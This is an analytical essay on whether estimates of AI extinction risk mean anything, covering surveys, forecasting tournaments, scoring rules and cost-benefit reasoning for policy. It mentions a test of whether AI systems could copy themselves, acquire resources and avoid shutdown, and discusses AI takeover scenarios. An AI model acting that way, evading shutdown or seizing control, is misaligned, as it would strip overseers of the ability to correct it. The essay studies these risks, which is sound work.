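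Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts P(doom) with the merchant John Graunt's 1662 calculation, from London's parish death records, that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before the age of six. Graunt had a great many cases to work from, and anyone who doubted his figure could repeat the calculation.

Refusers often mention Knight's distinction first, but Knight thought that business people facing uncertainty still form the best estimate they can, and may then estimate how likely it is to be right. On his view, an AI researcher's 10% could be a real opinion, though not a measurement like Graunt's.

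In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article from February 1937, John Maynard Keynes argued that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for some matters, including the price of copper in 20 years' time and the prospect of a European war. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He did not mean that war was unlikely, and it began in Europe two and a half years later.

Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they do so by assuming the future will resemble the present, trusting that current opinion is sensible, and copying one another. Hinton's move from more than 50% to between 10% and 20% looks a lot like copying. Keynes thought that beliefs with such flimsy foundations could change suddenly and violently, as happens on stock markets. If he was right, someone who has a number today may have a very different one next month without having learned much.

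In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a way to show that people's choices sometimes fit no single probability. He imagined an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win £100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But most would also rather win if the ball is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow, because they know that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

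Suppose these people have a credence for each colour. Their first choice means that

P(red) > P(black)

and their second means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first choice. So no set of credences explains both choices, at least if people want the best chance of winning.

Someone who believes in sharp credences can call these people mistaken, though Ellsberg found that some experts in decision theory kept to their choices after he had shown them the contradiction. Others, such as Howard Raiffa, felt guilty and reconsidered. The urn case still shows that people can choose deliberately and fairly sensibly without having a number for everything, so a refuser who is asked "So how do you decide anything?" can point to it.

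### A range from one in a million to 20%

Philosophers call a belief with a range of probabilities an imprecise credence. Suppose a government minister thinks the probability of AI extinction is somewhere between one in a million and 20%, and can't narrow the range. She is considering precautions that would each remove a tenth of the risk. With eight billion people alive, each would save between 800 and 160 million lives in expectation.

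Each precaution also does harm, which the minister measures, for simplicity, in lives lost, such as those of patients who would get new medicines too late. A precaution's break-even probability is the probability of extinction above which it is worth taking despite that harm.

| Cost in lives | Break-even probability | What the range implies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 8 million | Take the precaution |
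| 1 million | 0.125% | Undecided |
| 200 million | 25% | Reject it |

The minister can make the first and last of these decisions without settling on a single number. She can also prefer a precaution that removes a fifth of the risk to one that removes a tenth, if their drawbacks are equal. But her range doesn't settle whether to take the precaution that would cause a million deaths, because it is worth taking at 1% and not at 0.01%, and her range includes both.

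She could adopt a further rule for such cases, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, and judge each option by its worst expected result across the range. The minister would then take the precaution, just as if she had a credence of 20%, but 20% still would not be her real number. Suppose she could bet on an event with the same range, using a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Under the rule, she would buy the ticket only at a price below one ten-thousandth of a penny, and sell one only for more than 20p. A person with a credence of 20% would buy it at 19p.

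New evidence may not help her much. Suppose she learns something 100 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises the bottom of her range from one in a million to 0.01%, and the top from 20% to about 96%. But the break-even probability of 0.125% is still inside her range, so she is as undecided as before. The evidence would have to be about 1,250 times more likely if the danger is real to raise the bottom of her range above 0.125%.

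Things are worse for someone who takes Hinton's joke literally and allows every probability strictly between 0 and 100%. No evidence short of proof can narrow that range, because for any probability you name, some starting point in the range would have led to it after updating on the evidence. Someone with this range can't learn from such evidence, so they aren't open-minded in any useful sense.

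The obvious remedy is a narrower range, but then the minister has to defend both ends. If she puts one end at one in a million, she has to explain why it isn't one in a billion or one in a thousand. Sceptics who say that nobody can justify 10% can raise the same objection to each end of her range. An imprecise credence is therefore no easier to justify than a sharp one, though it is more honest.

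The middle of her range depends on how she spreads her belief across it. If she spreads it evenly between one in a million and 20%, the average is about 10%. But she might think that the step from one in a million to one in 100,000 matters as much as the step from 1% to 10%, and spread her belief evenly over the powers of ten. The average is then about 1.6%, and the median, with half her belief on each side, is about 0.045%.

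Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a note on AI as Normal Technology that the usual scoring rules encourage forecasters to report the average of their range of estimates, though the median may be closer to what most of us would call their true belief. In the minister's case, the average is about 37 times the median. A forecasting tournament could make her submit a number, but that wouldn't prove she had it beforehand.

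### Whether beliefs should be sharp

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that a rational person needs an exact probability rather than a range, even in cases that seem to favour ranges. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) starts with one of these cases. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste sounds ridiculous.

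Here is his argument with numbers to suit the minister. Suppose that her range of one in a million to 20% now applies to a nationwide blackout before 2030, so that people will be around to settle the bets. She learns that someone is going to offer her two bets, one straight after the other:

- The first pays her £10 if there is no blackout and costs her £90 if there is.
- The second costs her £5 if there is no blackout and pays her £95 if there is.

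Anyone who takes both bets is sure to gain £5, so turning both down would be foolish. A person with a single credence would never do so, because the first bet is favourable below 10% and the second above 5%. But the minister's range includes probabilities at which the first bet is bad and others at which the second is bad. If she is allowed to reject any bet that looks bad somewhere in her range, she can reject both and give up the £5.

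She could make it a rule to accept the second bet if she has rejected the first. Elga objects that having rejected the first bet does not change what she would win or lose on the second, and he asks why it should affect her decision.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga demands too much, and that people with imprecise credences can still make reasonable sequences of choices. The minister knows that both bets are coming, so she can compare whole plans before the first one arrives. Taking both bets leaves her better off than taking neither, whatever happens, so she can rule out taking neither. She then has to stick to her plan, but people often do that. For example, someone who has decided to take one of two trains will take the second if they skip the first.

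That seems a good enough answer, though it requires the minister to know what is coming. People who don't know can't plan this way, and may pass up a sure gain without noticing. But the minister wouldn't look foolish for doing so, since she couldn't have known that the second bet would complete the pair.

Even if Elga is right, his conclusion is about what people should believe. It would mean that someone who refuses to give a number for AI extinction lacks a probability that a rational person would have, not that they secretly have one. Nor would it help anyone find the number. A minister who picked 7% at random would satisfy Elga's argument as well as one who picked 0.001%, and neither could justify a new law to a company that had to obey it.

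### Probability and confidence

Some people who refuse to give a number do have one but have little confidence in it, as Nanda's answer suggests. Probability and confidence are easy to confuse because people use "uncertain" for both.

If a bag contains one red ball and nine white ones, the chance of drawing red is 10%. If someone instead hands you one of ten bags at random, nine with only white balls and one with only red, the chance that your first ball is red is also 10%. But if you draw a red ball and put it back, the chance that your next draw from the same bag is red is still 10% in the first case and 100% in the second. The two cases are equally good for a single bet, but if you could pay to look at one ball before betting, the look would be worth much more in the second case.

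The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018): how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much the estimate might change in response to new information. Before American forces raided a house in Pakistan in 2011, for example, intelligence officers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was inside ran from 40% or less up to 95%. President Obama treated the chance as about even. He also needed to know whether he would learn much more from another month of watching the house, and he couldn't work that out from a probability alone.

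Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and think that forecasts of AI extinction do badly on the first two counts. The third may be the most useful for policy. Marcus's jump to 3% in two months showed that his estimate was very sensitive to news. Someone in his position could say, "I'd put it at 3%, but there's about a one-in-four chance that I'll be at 10% next year, and otherwise I'll probably be under 1%." A government could learn from this both how worried that person is and how much it might gain by waiting. The possible future estimates have to average out to 3%, because someone who expects to be more worried next year, on average, should already be more worried.

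Saying all that takes longer than saying "3%", and newspapers would probably print only the 3%. That is a reason for someone like Nanda to keep quiet, but it doesn't affect whether Nanda has a number. Low confidence in an estimate also doesn't make the estimate lower. A person with little faith in their own 10% could have guessed too high or too low.

### "About a thousandfold"

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to giving their own number. They say in brackets that Khan's 15% is "about a thousandfold higher" than a figure they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist. Dividing 15% by 1,000 gives 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700.

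The remark is about when a label fits, so it would be unfair to treat 0.015% as their credence. A person can say that nobody under six feet counts as tall without revealing their own height. The remark doesn't put an upper limit on their credence either. It would if they also called themselves techno-optimists, but they don't in the essay, and their advice to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible doesn't assume that it is.

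The remark is then a point about words, and a rather strict one, because the label would require an estimate of about 0.015% or less. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave 0.38%, about 25 times too high. Pope and Belrose's 1% is about 67 times too high, even though they called their essay *AI is easy to control*. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would qualify. Narayanan and Kapoor may only have meant that 15% is wildly too high, and chosen "a thousandfold" for effect.

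Still, they could hardly use the figure this way if they thought probabilities of AI extinction were meaningless. The remark fits their stated view that the estimates are unjustified, and it is reasonable to ask them whether they think AI extinction this century is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of 6,700. If they have no opinion, they have no number near 1 in 6,700, and their refusal is as complete as it sounds. If they answer "less likely", they are making a tiny-probability claim and would owe their readers the kind of justification they ask of Hubinger.

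## Whether estimates of extinction risk carry information

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor did compare AI extinction with the bag of 6,700 balls, and called it less likely. Readers would learn what they believed, but might learn nothing about AI. An estimate carries information about a risk only if the person giving it would probably have given a different estimate had the risk been different. A thermometer stuck at 20°C gives no information about the temperature, even when it happens to be right.

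Researchers can test only indirectly whether estimates of extinction risk carry information, because they can't change the true risk to see whether the estimates follow. They can check whether the estimates shift with things that don't affect the risk, such as who answers, how the question is worded and how long people argue about it. They can also score the same people's predictions about events whose outcomes are now known.

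### What months of argument changed

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among its 169 forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the experts knew fields relevant to existential risk. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them with their own group, joined mixed teams, and then read what other teams had written. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

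The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. In a test on the effects of COVID policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The method works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, because the truth is then the best guess at other people's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor object on AI as Normal Technology that more thought may not help when there is so little evidence. Forecasters may then find it easiest to predict each other's answers by starting from the last published median. Those in a second tournament could therefore agree more than those in the first without having learned more about AI.

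The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The experts disagreed even more among themselves, with every estimate in their highest quarter at least 48 times any in their lowest. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that in the institute's smaller 2023 study, the worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions that would change their estimates the most and would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap by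 only about one percentage point, and neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

An estimate can carry information even when people persistently disagree about it. If a geologist and an astrologer argued about an earthquake for two months and neither changed their mind, the geologist's estimate would still be informative. But the sceptics and the worried experts had heard each other's arguments and weighed them differently, so anyone who wants to rely on one group needs a further reason to think it weighed them better.

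### One in 50 or one in 30 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who had no special knowledge of the subject. When they answered in percentages, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. The institute then asked people from the same sample again, this time giving them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

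The second figure for AI is 600,000 times smaller than the first. These graduates rated extinction from AI as 6,000 times more likely than the lightning death in the example when they answered in percentages, but a hundred times less likely when they answered in odds.

titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain person to stay close to whatever number they have just seen or thought of. In a well-known experiment, people who had seen a roulette wheel stop on a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries were in the United Nations. "1 in X" may bring lotteries to mind, and the lightning example pushes people further in that direction. But percentages may push them the other way, since most percentages in daily life lie between 1 and 100, and hardly anyone says "0.000003%".

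A sceptic therefore can't treat the graduates' 1 in 30 million as their real opinion and dismiss their 2% as a mistake without evidence that asking for odds gives more accurate answers. Researchers could test this by asking about a rare event whose probability scientists know, such as a giant eruption at Yellowstone, and seeing which format brought people closer to the scientists' figure. The experiment with the graduates also weakens a method of getting numbers from people who refuse to give them. Someone asked to compare the chance of AI extinction with the chance of drawing the one red ball from various bags may be influenced by the sizes of the bags.

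The effect of question format is most serious for tiny probabilities given without an argument. Someone who reaches "one in a million" by working through a chain of conditions can defend each step, but someone who uses it as the usual phrase for something very unlikely might have said 1% if asked for a percentage. The same doubt applies to an offhand 10%, though that estimate would probably fall less, and most people would still find the lower figure alarming.

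The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed between the two versions. It was two-fifths in percentages and half in odds. So the answers may show roughly how these graduates ranked AI among the threats to humanity, even though they don't show how likely the graduates considered any of those threats.

The graduates may have been unusually easy to sway. Superforecasters practise with probabilities and have more reason to notice when two of their answers conflict. But they also gave their 0.38% when asked for a percentage, and the experiment doesn't show what they would have said if the institute had asked for odds.

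For some questions, background knowledge limits how wrong a guess can be. In titotal's example, someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is below a billion and probably above 10,000, so even a bad guess will be off by a factor of 100,000 at most. Probabilities have no such lower limit. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

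### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys come from a series led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that future AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. This question covers more outcomes than the XPT's, because humanity could survive and still lose control of its future.

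Grace's team conducted the latest round in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that more than half of them gave this outcome at least a 10% chance, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Because most were academics without a company affiliation, Alexander cites the survey against the theory that AI companies invented the danger to sell their products, and it is good evidence on that point.

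In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. A figure slightly above half could therefore come from the wording rather than from an increase in concern.

Wording affects these researchers' forecasts about technology even more. In the 2023 round, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second date should be 69 years after the first. The researchers' knowledge of AI evidently didn't prevent this inconsistency.

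Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more likely to answer. Only about 15% of those invited to the 2023 survey took part, so this bias could be large. Suppose that half of those who answered would put the risk at 10% or more, but only a quarter of those who didn't answer would. The share among everyone invited would then be about 29%, which is still a large minority of the field. Grace thinks that people have underestimated how robust the surveys are, partly because her team described its methods too briefly in 2022.

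The choice of respondents can greatly change the estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to hear about the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, they answered a slightly modified version of Grace's question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. These people had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, so their mean is not a measure of public opinion. Still, a newspaper could report the chance of disaster as "half" or "5%" depending on which of the two surveys it cited, even though they asked nearly the same question.

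Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging people's estimates of extinction risk makes them more accurate. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. But averaging can't remove an error that most of the crowd shares. For example, if people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, they may all overestimate how much damage it could do.

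### Why 241 similar answers count for so little

A November 2026 study shows that agreement can be misleading. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey, five times each. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of the human researchers had ranged from 0 to 70%.

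Agreement among the language models is weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among 241 engineers who had inspected a bridge separately, because the models learn from much of the same text, including newspaper reports of expert surveys. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of the explanations they gave for their answers. Developers also train their models to answer sensitive questions in particular ways. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements.

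A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors make extra opinions worthless. If n estimates are equally reliable, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r, then their average is as accurate as this number of independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, their estimates carry about as much information as two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9 the equivalent number is 1.1, so the other 240 models add almost nothing to the first. Nobody knows the true correlation, because measuring it would require knowing the true risk. The narrow range of the estimates is no evidence that the correlation is low, since they would be just as close together if the models had all picked up the same mistaken figure.

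Some of the differences between models are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities, but the same pattern might appear if those models had learned more of the pessimistic literature in training. Researchers could separate these explanations by training a model on text without any published estimates and then asking it for one.

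Giving models more time to reason hardly changed their estimates, though it made them less certain. Nearly half of the variation in single answers came from repeating the question to the same model with the same settings, so a person who asks a chatbot for its P(doom) once will not learn much even about that chatbot.

### Records on questions with answers

Probability estimates carry information in some fields where people once considered them arbitrary. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Zeckhauser, Tetlock and two colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts of world politics. They rounded the forecasts to a few broad categories, like those intelligence analysts express with words such as "unlikely", and scored them again. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the detail removed by rounding had carried information.

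The result is good evidence against the claim that numbers add nothing to words. It doesn't show whether 0.38% is a better estimate of AI extinction risk than 3%, because the researchers could only show that the extra precision was useful by comparing the forecasts with what happened.

AI systems have become good at such questions too. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said that the best AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. In a Metaculus contest reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters still led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

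Human and AI forecasters both do worse when the subject is AI itself. Alexander calls this a "forecasting anomaly". In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would, by the end of the year, solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September. One event with a 5% forecast would mean little on its own, but the errors have mostly been in the same direction.

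The Forecasting Research Institute found the same thing in 2025, when it scored 38 of the XPT's questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but on four tests of AI's abilities, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%.

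Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd underestimated it too, expecting models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey of researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, some 28 years too late.

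Some forecasts of AI have done better. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the 352 researchers who answered Grace's 2016 survey with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Respondents expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the actual best was 40.7%, but their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low.

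### Whether the errors carry over to extinction

These records remove one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who gave the XPT's estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, because people trained in forecasting usually forecast better than specialists. But the AI experts have since done better on questions about AI's abilities.

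But underestimating the speed of progress may explain only a small part of a low estimate. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 50% chance that AI would surpass people by 2100, and a 0.76% chance that it would kill everyone if it did. Faster progress might persuade this person that such AI was certain to arrive. Their estimate would then double to 0.76%, still only a quarter of the experts' 3%. To get closer to 3%, they would also have to think such AI was more likely to kill everyone. They might think so if faster progress left governments less time to prepare, but a mathematics score doesn't show how much that would matter.

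Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now. So they have underestimated AI's abilities but not its economic effects. Extinction would require both great abilities and an enormous effect on the world. Forecasters have predicted effects much better so far, at least partly because little has happened.

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) explains why skill at short-run questions may not extend to distant ones. Forecasters improve by making predictions, seeing the results and correcting their habits, which they can't do when the results take decades. Some of the habits they learn may even make their long-run forecasts worse. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for predicting next month, but could be bad advice for predicting 2100. If superforecasters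 apply it to AI extinction, a habit that helped them build their excellent records could lead them to underestimate the risk.

Good forecasters also disagree with one another. In *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different*, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why a group of skilled forecasters had put a risk from AI at 25% when the Metaculus community gave 2% to 2.5%. A reply pointed out that one member of the group was about as accurate on Metaculus as the whole community combined. So two sources with similar records on ordinary questions were about ten times apart on AI risk, and we can't tell from their records which was closer.

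### The perfect forecaster and the cautious one

In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, even if skill did transfer, a better record wouldn't show whose extinction estimate is more accurate, because overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's record. Someone who gives AI extinction a 1% chance could have a better record than someone who gives it one in a million, and still overestimate rare events by a factor of thousands.

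AI as Normal Technology supports this with a thought experiment. The true probabilities of a large number of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows and reports each probability. Forecaster G also knows them but never reports a figure below 1%. F is clearly the better forecaster, and the question is how many forecasts we would have to score to have a 95% chance of F scoring better than G.

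Their answer is around a hundred million with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). They conclude that nobody could ever detect the fault in G's forecasts.

The hundred million leaves out some constant factors, and with them the figure is about two billion. These figures are so large because F and G answer different questions. One of them will happen to get more events that are hard to predict or that have surprising outcomes, and this luck hides the small difference in skill. But the organisers of a tournament can give everyone the same questions. F and G then make the same forecast and get the same score whenever the true probability is above 1%, so that luck cancels out.

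To find how many shared questions it would take, write ε for the lowest figure that G will give, and p for a true probability below ε. On such a question, F's lead over G under the logarithmic score changes as follows:

- If the event doesn't happen, F gains ln((1 − p) / (1 − ε)), which is about ε − p.
- If the event happens, F loses ln(ε / p).

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5%, and forecaster F estimates 0.5% while forecaster G estimates 1%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, F has a 99.5% chance of scoring about 0.005 higher than G and a 0.5% chance of scoring 0.69 lower, for an average advantage of about 0.0015.

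F's gain averages ε/4 over all values of p between 0 and ε. Only a fraction ε of the questions have a true probability that low, so the average gain over all questions is ε²/4. When ε is 0.01, the average gain is 0.000025 per question.

The luck that remains comes almost entirely from the rare events that do happen. The average of F's squared gain or loss over all questions is also about ε²/4, and its square root gives a standard deviation of ε/2 per question, or 0.005. Over N questions, F's expected lead grows in proportion to N, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √N. F has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

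N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √N × ε/2

√N = 3.29 / ε

N ≈ 10.8 / ε²

With ε at 0.01, this comes to about 108,000 questions. The same calculation with the Brier score gives about 81,000 instead of a trillion.

Most of those questions are still useless, because F and G differ on only one in a hundred. A tester could ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, such as rare accidents that insurers have counted for decades. The average gain per question is then ε/4 and the standard deviation is √ε/2, so the number of questions required falls to 10.8/ε, or about 1,080. This calculation is rough because only about five of those events would happen, so a careful tester would want a few hundred more questions.

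A human forecaster would find a thousand such questions tedious, but an AI forecaster could answer them quickly and cheaply. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that the fault is undetectable in general, though they are right about most existing records, which contain far fewer questions about such rare events. The contest Wilson describes shows that good forecasters can be hard to separate even on ordinary questions.

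### Why extinction is still out of reach

Passing the test would show that a forecaster is willing to go below 1% when the evidence justifies it. If that forecaster then gave AI extinction a 1% chance, nobody could dismiss the figure as the lowest number the forecaster ever uses. But the insurers' events have known frequencies, and someone who had learned those frequencies might be no better than anyone else at judging the risk from a superintelligence.

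Testing smaller probabilities also requires many more questions. To detect that a forecaster never goes below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 108,000 questions about events even rarer than that. If the forecaster's minimum is one in a million, the tester would need nearly 11 million. Few events that rare have records good enough to show how often they happen. A sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million is claiming precision that hardly anyone could demonstrate on any subject.

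The Forecasting Research Institute has found a partial substitute for history in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. According to Alexander, its researchers can replay a saved game as often as they like to see how often each result occurs, or change one decision and measure the effect. They can then check a forecaster's probability for a single game against the true frequency. But doing well would show skill at a game with fixed rules, while much of the disagreement about AI extinction concerns things that have never existed.

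Scoring the extinction forecasts themselves would encourage overconfidence. The logarithmic score is supposed to discourage it by giving an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, but nobody could impose that penalty after extinction. If humanity survived to score the XPT's extinction forecasts in 2101, the best score would go to whoever had come closest to zero, even if the true risk had been 20%.

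## What each kind of dismissal implies for policy

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check a forecast of extinction. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, one of the bills under discussion in Washington in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until safety rules were set, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

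All three kinds of sceptic might oppose this bill, but they would disagree about what to do instead. Someone who thinks the probability of extinction is tiny should still support a precaution that is cheap enough. Someone who refuses to quantify the risk can support measures that would help however large the risk is. Someone who considers the scenario science fiction has no reason to support precautions against it, though they may want to regulate AI for other reasons.

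### Break-even probability

Someone with a number should support a precaution if that number is above the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost / (value of what would be lost × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a measure would cost Americans $100 billion, including any benefits of AI they would have to give up, and would remove a tenth of the risk. Count only the 340 million or so people in the United States, and value each life at $13 million. The measure then breaks even at

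$100 billion / (340 million × $13 million × 0.1) ≈ 0.023%

Two people can both think extinction is very unlikely and still disagree about the measure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should reject it, because at that risk its expected benefit is only $44 billion, while someone who accepts the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% should support it, because the expected benefit is then about $1.7 trillion.

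Economists derive figures like the $13 million from what people pay to avoid small risks, not from a price at which anyone would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. At the break-even point in the example, each American pays about $294 to reduce their own chance of dying by about 1 in 44,000.

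Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.023% |
| Each life is worth $10 million | 0.029% |
| Extinction would come in 30 years, with future losses discounted at 3% a year | 0.055% |
| The measure costs $1 trillion | 0.23% |
| The measure removes a hundredth of the risk | 0.23% |
| All eight billion people count, at $13 million each | 0.001% |

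The person at 0.38% accepts the measure in every row, while the person at 0.01% accepts it only if the whole world counts.

The least certain assumption is how much of the risk the money would remove. The economist Charles Jones is much less optimistic in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In his main case, half of the risk would remain however much people spent, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Spending $100 billion would then remove only about 0.12% of the risk, and the break-even probability would rise to about 1.9%. Even Pope and Belrose, who put the risk at 1%, should reject the measure on those assumptions. A person can therefore oppose a safety programme because it would do too little, even if they don't think the danger is negligible.

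In his main case, which assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing that risk, though he would spend nothing if it were 0.1%. He points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

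The 15.8% spending rate in the March 2025 draft looks far too high given Jones's own value of $10 million per life. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person and, in his model, lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction is worth only $33,000 per person. The model seems to count ten years of spending as one year's sacrifice. His simpler calculation of $100,000 per person is sound, but it values removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

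### Weighing growth against extinction

Slowing AI down could also deprive people of the wealth and medicines it might have produced. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large a one-off risk of extinction people should accept if AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

The largest acceptable extinction risk depends on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is 2 or 3, people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming much richer and have a lot to lose by dying. Jones finds that the largest acceptable risk is about 35% when risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3.

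These limits rise sharply if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The acceptable risk is then 29% at a risk aversion of 2, and 26.5% at 3. Someone who agreed with Hubinger's 10% could therefore want AI companies to carry on if they expected AI to double lifespans, while someone who put the risk at 3% could want them to stop if they expected only faster growth. Jones adds that waiting may be better than either if safety research can lower the risk in the meantime.

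Growiec and Prettner (2025) are much stricter in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In the April 2026 version, they assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that people discount the future at 3% a year. People with a risk aversion of 1.5 would then accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it was below 0.28%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% would be too high. With a risk aversion of 1, they would accept a risk of up to 45%, and with 2, only about 1 in 87,000.

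Growiec and Prettner differ from Jones mainly in how they value life. Jones follows US practice and takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption. In Growiec and Prettner's model, with a risk aversion of 1.5, it is worth 2(√C − 1) times a year's consumption, where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. Their results fit a C of about 47,000, which makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. That C looks more like an annual income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. With Jones's figure of six, C would be 16, and the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%.

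Growiec and Prettner also argue that even LeCun's low estimate would justify spending at least 10% of all consumption every year on avoiding the danger. But they assume in this calculation that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of killing everyone immediately and a 1% chance of doing so 50 years later. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% also accounts for the possibility that AI never takes over, which he presumably considers by far the most likely outcome.

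### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

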